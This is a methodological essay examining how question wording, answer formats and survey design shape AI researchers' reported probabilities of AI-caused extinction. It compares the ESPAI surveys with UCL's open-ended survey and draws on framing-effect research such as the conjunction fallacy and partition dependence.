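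An experiment could separate the effect of knowing the arguments from the effect of already believing them. An organisation with no position on AI risk could choose 200 researchers at random from ESPAI's list and pay them well for a week's work. Half would study the best arguments on both sides, with specialists available to answer questions, and half would study an unrelated AI topic. If the first group's answers ended up near the summit's 25%, that would suggest that risk specialists are worried because of what they have read. If they stayed near the other group's answers, that would suggest that the specialists' higher figures have more to do with who chooses to enter the field.

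## Does the wording of the probability questions change the answer?

Survey answers depend on how the questions are put as well as on who is asked. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by presenting the same question differently. ESPAI can reveal some of these effects because its organisers wrote several questions in more than one form and randomly assigned respondents to them. A clear gap between the groups' answers must therefore come from the difference in form.

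### The same event, 69 years apart

ESPAI's largest framing effect is on forecast dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance of the automation of every occupation ("full automation of labor" in the survey) only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the forecasts put it 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, and it was 56 years in 2024.

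Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation differ. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some respondents may not have considered physical work unless the question mentioned occupations, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the questions were only about feasibility.

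A simpler change of format doubled the expected wait for HLMI. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. Grace and colleagues got the published date of 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves, with equal weight for the two formats. The date therefore combines the answers of two groups that differed by 17 years only because of the format.

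Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. Psychologists have found that people are less overconfident when they judge the chance of a given range than when they supply the range themselves, which is a weak reason to prefer fixed years. A better test would use questions whose answers will become known. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a suitable design, in which 1,147 people forecast quantities in both formats and answered some of the same questions again with the formats reversed.

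Framing effects are less of a problem for comparisons over time. Between 2022 and 2023 the combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, which is less than the gap between the two formats. But the wording was the same in both years, and the shift was also clear in the fixed-probabilities answers alone. Some changes of wording had no visible effect. In 2023, half of the respondents saw an extra example of AI safety research, about reducing bias in AI models, and their answers on how much society should prioritise such research were about the same as everyone else's.

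### A part that seems likelier than the whole

The answers about extinction varied less than the dates. In 2023 the median was 10% on the loss-of-control question and 5% on the general and 100-year questions. Neither narrower question should get a higher answer than the general one, because losing control of AI systems is only one way AI could cause extinction, and the next 100 years are only part of the future.

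The table compares the mean answers, using the averages and spreads that Grace and colleagues report in the preprint.

| Question compared with the general question | Difference in means | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control question, 2022 | 4.8 points higher | 2.7 |
| Loss-of-control question, 2023 | 3.2 points higher | 1.2 |
| 100-year question, 2023 | 1.8 points lower | 1.1 |

The 100-year question is narrower than the general question and, as expected, has a lower mean, although the difference is small enough to be chance. The loss-of-control question is also narrower, but its mean in 2023 was higher, at 19.4% against 16.2% for the general question. That gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred surveys, and the gap in 2022 was in the same direction. This makes AI Impacts' early suggestion that the 2022 medians differed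 only because different people answered much less convincing.

The medians exaggerate the effect of the wording. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was only four percentage points higher on the loss-of-control question, but that put the share above half, so the median was 10% instead of 5%.

Each respondent saw only one of the three questions, so the contradiction is between groups that should have had the same opinions, not within any one person's answers. It doesn't show which group was wrong. Mentioning loss of control may have pushed answers up, or the general question may have been so vague that people overlooked some of the dangers it covers. A critic who thinks the figures are too high can't assume the first explanation is correct.

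Another possible explanation is that some respondents read the loss-of-control question as conditional: if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction? A higher answer to that would be consistent with a lower answer to the other question. AI Impacts could check by asking a few respondents to explain their answers, as it did with test respondents when it was developing the survey.

The contradiction weakens one of AI Impacts' arguments. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that if respondents put the risk at 5% or more within a century, or from a more specific version of the problem, the group must think the overall risk is at least 5%. That would follow if the answers obeyed the rules of probability, but the answers about loss of control don't. The conclusion still holds because the median answer to the general question is itself 5%.

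### Why naming a cause can raise an estimate

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this by asking one group to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group to estimate the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The second group, which had a cause it could picture, gave higher estimates, even though every such Californian flood is also a North American one.

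The loss-of-control question resembles the earthquake question in that it suggests how the event might happen. It gives "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, whereas respondents asked about "future AI advances" have to imagine for themselves how extinction might come about.

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains such results more generally. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability is then:

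probability = support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternative)

A more detailed description can bring to mind evidence that a vague one doesn't. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than to death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing.

A modest increase in support would be enough to explain ESPAI's results. If the alternative, that AI doesn't cause extinction or anything similar, has a support of 100, then a probability of 16.2% requires a support of about 19.3 for extinction, and 19.4% requires about 24.1. So mentioning loss of control would have to make extinction seem about 25% better supported.

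Respondents gave the highest answers to the question that does specify a mechanism, however broadly, which is relevant to van Erven's complaint about the missing mechanism. Asking them to estimate each step in a chain of events separately might have led to lower answers, since multiplying several probabilities can quickly produce a small one.

### Five options and the pull towards 20%

The number of options can also influence an estimate. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people dividing 100% among several outcomes tend to start from an equal split and adjust too little. They called this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities. People who know little about a subject tend to stay closer to the equal split.

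ESPAI's five-outcome question has this format. An equal split would give 20% to each outcome, including "extremely bad". In 2023 the median for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, so respondents clearly moved a long way from 20%. But they may not have moved far enough. A simple model treats each answer as a mixture of the equal split and the person's real belief:

answer = pull × 20% + (1 − pull) × belief

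A pull of 0 means the format had no effect, and a pull of 1 means the person just divided 100% equally. The table shows which beliefs would produce the observed answers if everyone felt the same pull.

| Pull | Belief behind the median answer of 5% | Belief behind the mean answer of 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 5.3% |
| 0.45 | Impossible | 0% |

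The typical answer is therefore easily shifted. A pull of only 0.2 would turn a belief of about 1% into an answer of 5%. The mean shifts less, because much of it comes from people who answered well above 5%.

The direct questions provide a test of the model. They present only two possibilities, that the outcome happens or that it doesn't, so an equal split would be 50%. If partition dependence affects the answers, they should be higher than on the five-outcome question, and on average they were. In 2023 the mean was 16.2% on the general question, compared with 9% for an extremely bad outcome on the five-outcome question. Without partition dependence this would be odd, since "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist, both of which should make the 9% figure the higher one. Nearly everyone answered both types of question, so the same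 people gave the inconsistent answers.

The difference is clearest among high estimates. Only about one in ten respondents to the five-outcome question gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%, but at least a quarter of those who saw the loss-of-control question answered 29% or more. People may be reluctant to assign so much probability to one outcome when they have to divide 100% among five.

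If the two types of question measured the same belief, the 2023 means would imply a pull of 0.24 and an average belief of about 5.5%. But a pull of 0.24 towards 50% would make 12% the lowest possible answer to the general question, and at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so partition dependence can't have affected everyone that strongly. The gap between the two means was only 1.7 points in 2022, even though respondents saw the same options. Chance may explain some of that change, since only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, but something other than the format probably contributed.

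Respondents may not consider every kind of disempowerment extremely bad. A researcher who expects machines to run the world and treat people well might count that future when answering a direct question about disempowerment, but not when estimating the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The direct questions also came later in the survey, after people had spent more time thinking about AI's effects.

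The five options can't fully explain the answers, because Zhang and colleagues used almost the same list in 2019 and got a median of 2%. AI Impacts could measure the effect of the number of options by dividing "extremely good" into two options for half of the respondents. An equal spread of probability would then give each option about 17% instead of 20%. If this group gave lower answers for "extremely bad", the difference would come from the format, because the wording of that outcome would be the same.

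### From 2% to one in 30 million

All four of ESPAI's questions ask for percentages. The most striking evidence that this might matter comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament the institute ran between June and October 2022, in which specialists and people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts estimated various risks to humanity. For comparison, the institute asked 912 college graduates the same questions.

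The graduates' median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These numbers looked reasonable. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, notes in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *#200*, that they fell between the experts' estimates and the accurate forecasters' estimates. He says he first thought the institute could simply have asked random people on the internet.

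The institute then asked the same group again, using a different method. It first gave them ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning during their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10,000,000). The participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Median when typing a percentage | Median after seeing the examples | Reduction |
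|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

One in 30 million is about 0.0000033%. If ESPAI's respondents reacted the same way, a median of 5% would become roughly one in 12 million.

The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which mattered. Percentages could push estimates too high because people mostly see them in the range from 1 to 99, where 5% sounds very low. One in 20 doesn't sound low next to the odds of being struck by lightning. But the examples could push estimates too low, since a list that includes one-in-ten-million events may suggest that such small numbers are expected.

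Karger's team found signs of this in a follow-up. When they removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger told 80,000 Hours that these people might be bad at judging small probabilities, or might only mean that the risk is very low. If they meant the latter, neither 2% nor one in 30 million measures their belief.

The same interview includes an example of how much a person's probability estimate can differ from what their attitude suggests. A New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said that she had to be an optimist and then put the chance at about 15%.

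Examples can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, much closer to the correct figure of about one in 50,000. Her revision shows why reference points might sometimes help, but it is a single case and doesn't prove that they improve estimates of extinction, for which nobody knows the right answer.

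### Other surveys of the public

Grace wrote in October 2025 that, as far as she knew, researchers had seen this effect only once, but older surveys contain something similar. *public opinion about existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes several studies that Spencer Greenberg ran on Mechanical Turk in 2017. He asked Americans how likely humans were to go extinct within 50 years and had them choose from 18 options, six of which were below 1%. Two of the studies used identical wording and had more than 200 participants each, yet the median was 1% in one and a tiny fraction of a percent in the other. The post gives the lower median as .00001% in one place and .0001% in another, so it was at least 10,000 times smaller than 1%.

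The means varied far less than the medians, ranging from 11% to 18%. In every study, between 11% and 18% of participants also put the chance of extinction at 50% or higher. Offering very small probabilities as answer options can evidently lower the median while a sizeable minority still gives very high answers.

In the post's own 2018 study, 395 Americans typed a percentage instead. Their median estimates for extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. Although the text box allowed fractions of a percent, no more than 5% of them gave an answer between 0% and 1%, and many more answered exactly 0% or 1%. The study also compared "go extinct" with "be wiped out" and found no significant difference. This change in wording had less effect than Greenberg's choice of options seems to have had.

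Verbal scales and percentages can also give very different impressions of how likely people think an outcome is. According to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely" when they chose from a verbal scale. In the next survey, which asked for the percentage chance by 2100, the median was about 15%. Rethink Priorities (2024), the group behind this work, notes that the most common answer was about 1%. Some of the difference could come from who answered or from the period each question covered. But at least some people who answered 10% or 15% would probably also have called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

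### Do AI researchers mean 5% when they write it?

When Karger gave his interview, the institute had not tried the lightning experiment on experts or accurate forecasters. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on these groups because most of the experts already had considered opinions and the forecasters were used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the public's estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million, experts' estimates could fall by a factor of 10,000 and still be less affected.

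Grace and colleagues also suggest that researchers' knowledge of AI and quantitative training may protect them from framing effects. This is plausible, but the protection is incomplete, since the same researchers' estimates of the time until HLMI doubled when the question format changed.

Grace gives several reasons in the FAQ for thinking that respondents do mean something like 5%. One is that a person who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0% or 1%. This addresses rounding, but not the possibility that people choose 5% because it sounds very low. The college graduates are a counterexample, because their median for extinction from any cause was 5% when they typed a percentage and one in 15 million when they didn't. At least some people who would otherwise give a tiny probability therefore give a much larger one when they have to type a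 percentage.

Her argument from the rest of the answers is better. She asks what 10% and 50% mean if 5% really means less than 1%, since it would be strange if everyone who gave those higher answers was also trying to express a minuscule chance. This is a reason to take the high estimates literally, but not the median. In Greenberg's studies the median fell sharply while many people continued to give high answers, and the same could happen in ESPAI. On the general question, 53% of respondents answered below 10%. If they all meant "practically zero", the median would be practically zero too. But 47% would still have given at least 10%, and the mean would fall only from 16.2% to a little over 13%.

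It would take much less to move the median slightly below 5%. On the five-outcome question, that would happen if a little over two in five of the people who answered between 5% and 10% meant a number below 5%.

Grace also argues that people who think about AI risk for longer will eventually come across other examples of rare events. If such examples reliably lowered estimates, these people should give lower numbers, but respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher ones. This is weak evidence, because those people differ in other ways. Some presumably kept thinking about the risk because they already considered it serious. Reading about AI also differs from comparing its dangers with lightning just before giving an estimate.

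Finally, Grace points out that even if the effect is real, the lower answers might not be more reliable. She is right, and the fact that some people chose the lowest number on the list is a good reason to doubt those answers. But the same doubt applies to precise figures of any size. An answer of 2% may depend on being asked for a percentage, just as one in 30 million may depend on the examples given.

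Explaining percentages more carefully might not help. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), another survey of AI researchers, told respondents what probabilities of 0%, 50% and 100% mean, and what it means for a probability to be above or below 50%. That guidance can't help anyone choose between 5% and 0.005%. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament's future, lists better methods for estimating low probabilities as a planned research topic. Karger told 80,000 Hours that an experiment with a few hundred people, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, had found early signs that some methods produce more accurate answers than others on questions where the truth is known.

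ESPAI could test whether wording changes its respondents' answers at almost no extra cost, since it already assigns questions at random. The original experiment changed both the number format and the type of example, and a commenter on the tournament announcement proposed separating the two. Some people would see rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Others would see common events written as odds, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five or a 1-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. Adding the two remaining combinations would make four groups. With 650 researchers in each group, AI Impacts could estimate the share who give at least a 10% chance, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

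### What doesn't depend on the wording

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence is that the results held up across the wordings AI Impacts tried. On each of the four questions in 2023, more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Asking for odds instead of percentages would change this only if it also lowered the high answers, and in Greenberg's studies many people still gave high answers when the list included many tiny probabilities.

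The exact figures are less certain. The highest of the four means was more than double the lowest. The medians were closer together, but because all four questions asked for percentages, their closeness doesn't rule out that many people who wrote 5% meant "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind.

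## Does asking about extinction create the concern it measures?

ESPAI's extinction questions differ in wording, but all of them bring up the subject, so even researchers who had never worried about extinction had to estimate its probability. In 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most, and about 3% wrote about existential risk. That result would make sense if ESPAI's questions had created the concern they measured, but also if many researchers see a small chance of extinction and worry more about other things.

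### What researchers wrote when nobody mentioned extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues picked 99,516 people at random from their list of people who had written AI preprints and emailed them in June 2024. They sent two reminders, offered no payment and closed the survey after a month. Of the 4,260 people in their analysis, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and three-quarters had jobs that mostly involved AI. The list was broader than ESPAI's, since it included scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it.

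One open question, which people answered in their own words, was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers, and the other 13% of respondents left the box empty. People may skip open questions because answering them sometimes takes more effort than ticking an option, as *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes.

The team sorted the answers into categories, or coded them, so that it could report percentages. It did this by hand after trying topic-modelling software and finding it unhelpful. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer up to three. The table shows the four largest categories and those closest to existential risk.

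| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and stays under human control) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified fears) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% comes to about 126 people. A category's apparent size depends partly on how finely the coders divide the subject. ESPAI's direct questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, but the UCL team counted disempowerment separately. The team also put an answer warning that AGI is approaching "but we are not ready" under "safety". The last five categories in the table add up to 12%, more than malicious use. Some answers may have had two or three of these codes, so the share of people who wrote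 about at least one of the five subjects is between 4% and 12%.

Merging categories also raises the counts for other worries. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so concern about how people use AI would remain well ahead. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in her article for Responsible AI UK that subjective judgment shaped the categories, and that the 3% figure is incomplete because a larger group wrote about control or alignment. A different coder might have arrived at 2% or 6%, but no plausible recount would make existential risk the main worry of most researchers.

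### The argument between the two survey teams

O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, and Grace gives it as 4%. Both are right, because the first counts all 7,595 people who started the survey and the second only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. When Grace compares the 4% with ESPAI's 15%, she uses the strictest count for UCL and a looser one for her own survey. The table applies the same rules to both surveys and gives each count as a share of all the addresses the team wrote to.

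| Who counts as taking part | UCL, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened or started the survey | 7.6% | 16% |
| Everyone who finished | 5.3% | 13% |
| Everyone in the analysis | 4.3% | 14% |

ESPAI did two to three times as well on every count, probably in large part because it paid people.

One of Grace's three other criticisms in the AI Impacts FAQ is that O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. They explain that they kept only people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. Leaving out the others is an ethical requirement, although it is odd that so many people would finish a survey without consenting to it.

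Grace also found the choice of population unclear when she wrote in October 2025 about the team's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The March 2026 paper largely resolves this by listing the four subject areas and the dates the team used to select authors.

Her remaining criticism, about nonresponse, is the most serious. ESPAI's organisers compared respondents with nonrespondents, but the UCL team doesn't report doing so, and it accepts that its respondents probably aren't perfectly representative. Still, nonresponse is unlikely to explain the 3%. Even if researchers who worry most about existential risk had been only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be under 7%.

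O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treated AI researchers as having special access to the future and asked them for forecasts, when it could have asked about their own field and concerns. They argue that a probability of extinction reveals very little about the variety of opinion or the uncertainty among researchers, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

The criticism about uncertainty is right, because someone who answers 5% after years of thought and someone who picks 5% in ten seconds look the same in the data. But ESPAI's answers run from 0% to 100% and its organisers stress how much respondents disagree, so the criticism about variety is wrong. ESPAI also asked about other risks, and those results are very similar to UCL's.

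Both teams had opinions about which risks deserve attention. ESPAI's funders care about extinction. UK Research and Innovation funded the UCL survey with public money through its Responsible AI programme. The UCL team concluded that policymakers should deal with risks of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Each team's best-known result comes from the type of question it preferred.

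### How a list changes people's choices

ESPAI's extinction questions are closed: they offer set options or ask for a number on a named outcome. *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (Schuman and Scott, 1987) showed how strongly closed questions can steer people. Schuman and Scott asked one group of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and only about 2% mentioned the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. A second group saw a list of those four problems and was invited to name a different one if they preferred, but 60% chose one of the four. Public schools were the choice of 32% of this group, compared with 1% of the first.

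The experiment partly supports ESPAI's critics. Naming a subject can make it seem far more important to people than it would if they had to think of it themselves. But Schuman and Scott's respondents had to choose only one subject, so anyone who chose public schools could not choose something else. ESPAI respondents, by contrast, could easily answer 0% for extinction, and many gave very low answers.

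Schuman and Scott also found a case where the open question was misleading. They asked people for the most important national or world event or change of the previous fifty years. Hardly anyone named the invention of the computer when the question was open, but about 30% chose it from a list of five. The word "event" probably made people think of wars and assassinations, so their failure to mention computers was poor evidence that they considered computers unimportant.

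Small changes to an open question can have an equally large effect. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly gave each person in a national sample one of four open questions, with about 200 people per question.

| Question | Named global warming or the environment | Named the economy or unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 1% | 49% |
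| Most important problem facing the world today | 7% | 32% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 14% | 21% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to prevent it | 25% | 10% |

All four groups answered in their own words. Anyone who asked only about the country today would have concluded that almost no American put the environment first. UCL's question was closest to that version because it used the present tense and set no time frame. More researchers would probably have written about extinction if the team had asked for the worst thing AI could do in the next century, assuming nobody prevents it. That wording would have its own bias, since respondents would have to ignore the chance that someone will solve the problem.

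UCL's question is also worded as if people are worried. Only 1.4% of the answers expressed no worry about AI, although 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. A critic could argue that this question, too, created some of the concern it measured.

Open questions are still useful for finding out what people have on their minds. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found in an experiment that, on balance, open answers reflect people's important concerns. So the UCL result is good evidence that few AI researchers have extinction uppermost in their minds, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

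### A 5% risk that isn't the main worry

Suppose a researcher is nearly certain that AI will flood elections with false information, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will eventually cause human extinction. If asked for one worry, this researcher might well write "misinformation", because it is happening now and people can do something about it. The same researcher would answer 5% in ESPAI, and both answers would be honest and consistent with each other.

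Open and closed questions produced very different results in the UCL survey. The closed question, taken from a survey of the British public, asked researchers to tick every harm they thought AI could cause. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. In the open question, 9% of answers mentioned misinformation and 4% mentioned privacy. Many researchers therefore left out harms they thought AI could cause, so leaving out existential risk doesn't show that they are unconcerned about it.

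False information was also the top concern among ESPAI's eleven scenarios. Grace and colleagues report that 86% of the 1,345 respondents gave it one of the two highest ratings, and 73% did the same for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. More than half gave such ratings to each of six scenarios, and more than 30% did so even for the lowest-ranked scenario.

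Those 1,345 people also answered the five-outcome question, and their answers suggest that many held both opinions. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the figure was the same in this half of the sample, where 86% rated false information a substantial or extreme concern, then at least 44% of this half did both, because 58% and 86% add up to 144%.

The two subjects also overlap, as the example of engineered viruses shows. A researcher who worries about terrorists using AI to start a pandemic would count as worried about "malicious use" in UCL's coding. The same worry could raise that researcher's answer to ESPAI's general extinction question, which covers any catastrophe that "future AI advances" might cause.

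Still, the UCL result is a reason for caution about ESPAI's numbers. If few researchers have extinction on their minds, many of ESPAI's respondents probably worked out a figure on the spot. Respondents had to give numbers for the five-outcome question before they could continue, so the results can't show how many had no considered opinion. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore’s “What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)”*, points out that the share of people who say "don't know" depends on how far the question encourages or forbids that answer. He warns equally against reading percentages as a literal picture of public opinion and against dismissing polls in the belief that clever wording can produce any result. AI Impacts could offer "no opinion" to a random half of its respondents and see how many choose it and whether the median changes among those who still give numbers.

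### Does it matter that respondents had to assume HLMI?

The five-outcome question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, an assumption that Dietterich objected to. It therefore asks for a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another is true. To get from there to the overall risk, a respondent would also need the chance that HLMI will ever exist:

overall risk = (chance of HLMI × risk with HLMI) + (chance of no HLMI × risk without HLMI)

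The second part covers disasters that weaker AI could cause, for example by helping someone design a virus. The table shows the overall risk estimate of a person who gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance if HLMI exists.

| Chance that HLMI will ever exist | Overall risk if AI is harmless without HLMI | Overall risk if there is a 1% risk without HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 75% | 3.8% | 4% |
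| 50% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 25% | 1.3% | 2% |

Dietterich's objection is fair as a criticism of how people use the result. Anyone who quotes the 5% from this question as the chance of disaster, without mentioning that it assumes HLMI will exist, overstates the risk perceived by researchers who doubt that it will. The difference is small for researchers who consider HLMI very likely. ESPAI respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, but not the chance that it would ever exist, so nobody can make this correction for the whole sample.

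The direct questions do not include the assumption, but their medians in 2023 were no lower than the median on the five-outcome question. Their means were higher, at 14% to 19% compared with 9%.

The overall risk is a weighted average of the risk with HLMI and the risk without it, so it has to lie between the two. Suppose a person gives the mean answers of 9% with HLMI and 16.2% overall, and thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of existing. That person would have to believe that AI carries a 45% risk of catastrophe if HLMI never arrives, which makes no sense. Something else about the questions, such as the number of options, must have pushed the answers apart, and it may be hiding a real effect of assuming that HLMI will exist. So that assumption can't be the only source of the 5% figure, but the comparison doesn't measure how much it matters.

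Everyone who reached the direct questions had already imagined a world with HLMI to answer the five-outcome question. Some may have kept assuming, without noticing, that HLMI would exist. AI Impacts could check this by asking a randomly chosen group the direct questions first.

The UCL survey offers some evidence from people who didn't have to assume anything. Of its respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey left the term undefined. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%). But about 95% of them named something else, so doubt about AGI can't be the main reason so few people wrote about extinction.

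### What respondents read before the question

Earlier questions can change how people answer later ones. If ESPAI had put frightening scenarios before its extinction questions, the probabilities people gave might be too high.

In 2023, about half of the respondents rated the eleven scenarios just before the five-outcome question, which was the first to mention extinction. The scenarios were mostly familiar dangers such as false information and inequality. Rating them first could have lowered respondents' answers by making extinction seem remote in comparison, or raised them by putting people in a worried mood.

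AI Impacts already has the data to find out which, because its software randomly assigned who saw the list. Comparing the two halves' answers to the five-outcome question would isolate the effect of seeing the list, with more than 1,300 people in each half.

The comparison might also help explain why the share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. AI Impacts notes that it changed the order of some questions between those surveys. If the list of scenarios explained the whole fall, the share would have stayed at 48% among the half of respondents who didn't see it and dropped to 28% among the half who did. A 20-point effect from one preceding question would be surprisingly large, but a smaller effect could explain part of the fall.

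*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much people's answers move when they hear a great deal about extinction. Kestin and Soares asked an audience at Harvard ESPAI's general question before and after an event of about an hour. At the event, Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin, a physicist, raised counterarguments. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies face little outside interference, and they offered ranges instead of asking for an exact percentage.

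Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61% chose the same range again, 33% chose a higher one and 7% a lower one. The average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Estimates rose most, by 12 points on average, among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, and fell slightly among the ten self-described experts.

A phrase in a questionnaire should affect people much less than an hour with a persuasive speaker, so these results make it hard to believe that merely mentioning extinction produces most of ESPAI's high answers. They are weaker evidence about the median. This audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone and already put the risk at around 50%, so its response is little guide to how easily a researcher could move from 1% to 5%. Many ESPAI respondents had also thought little about the subject, as had the people at Harvard whose answers moved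 most. Without a comparison group that heard a different talk, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from social pressure.

### A survey that both teams could design

Combining the two approaches in one survey would settle more than either team can alone. AI Impacts could ask a random third of its respondents UCL's open question at the start, before any mention of risk, and ask them for a probability of extinction later. Their answers would show how many people who name misinformation as their greatest worry also give extinction a probability of at least 5%. A second third could choose their greatest worry from a list that includes extinction, and the rest could be asked for the probability without either question first. The last group is necessary because an open question can affect later answers. *Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys*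 (2022), a study of attitudes to self-driving vehicles, cites earlier work by the same team in which open questions changed the answers to the closed questions after them.

Schuman describes a good way to stop such a survey from favouring one side. When a medical research society asked his centre at the University of Michigan to measure public support for experiments on animals from pounds, he agreed only if an opponent of the practice helped write the questions. The two sides settled most of their disagreements. For the two wordings still in dispute, he gave each version to a random part of the sample. One change of wording made little difference to the answers, but the other had a clear effect. Grace and O'Donovan have already criticised each other's surveys in public, so they could write the questions together and test any disputed wording the same way.

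## How much can researchers' estimates tell us about the risk?

Even if a survey reached every AI researcher and its questions were perfectly worded, the researchers' estimates could be wrong. In 2023, 1,321 people answered ESPAI's general question. Their mean answer was 16.2%, with a chance error of about 0.6 percentage points. That error measures how precisely the survey captured the average opinion of people willing to answer. The real risk could be far above 16% or close to zero.

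### The case against the numbers

In a 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using such estimates. They argue that forecasters have no known method for persuading a sceptic that a probability of extinction from AI is right.

Most risk estimates rely on past cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

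A tested theory can help researchers estimate the risk of an event that nobody has observed. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Some researchers have tried something similar for AI by assuming that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. This assumption is much less certain, and it bears on when powerful AI might arrive, not on whether anyone could control it.

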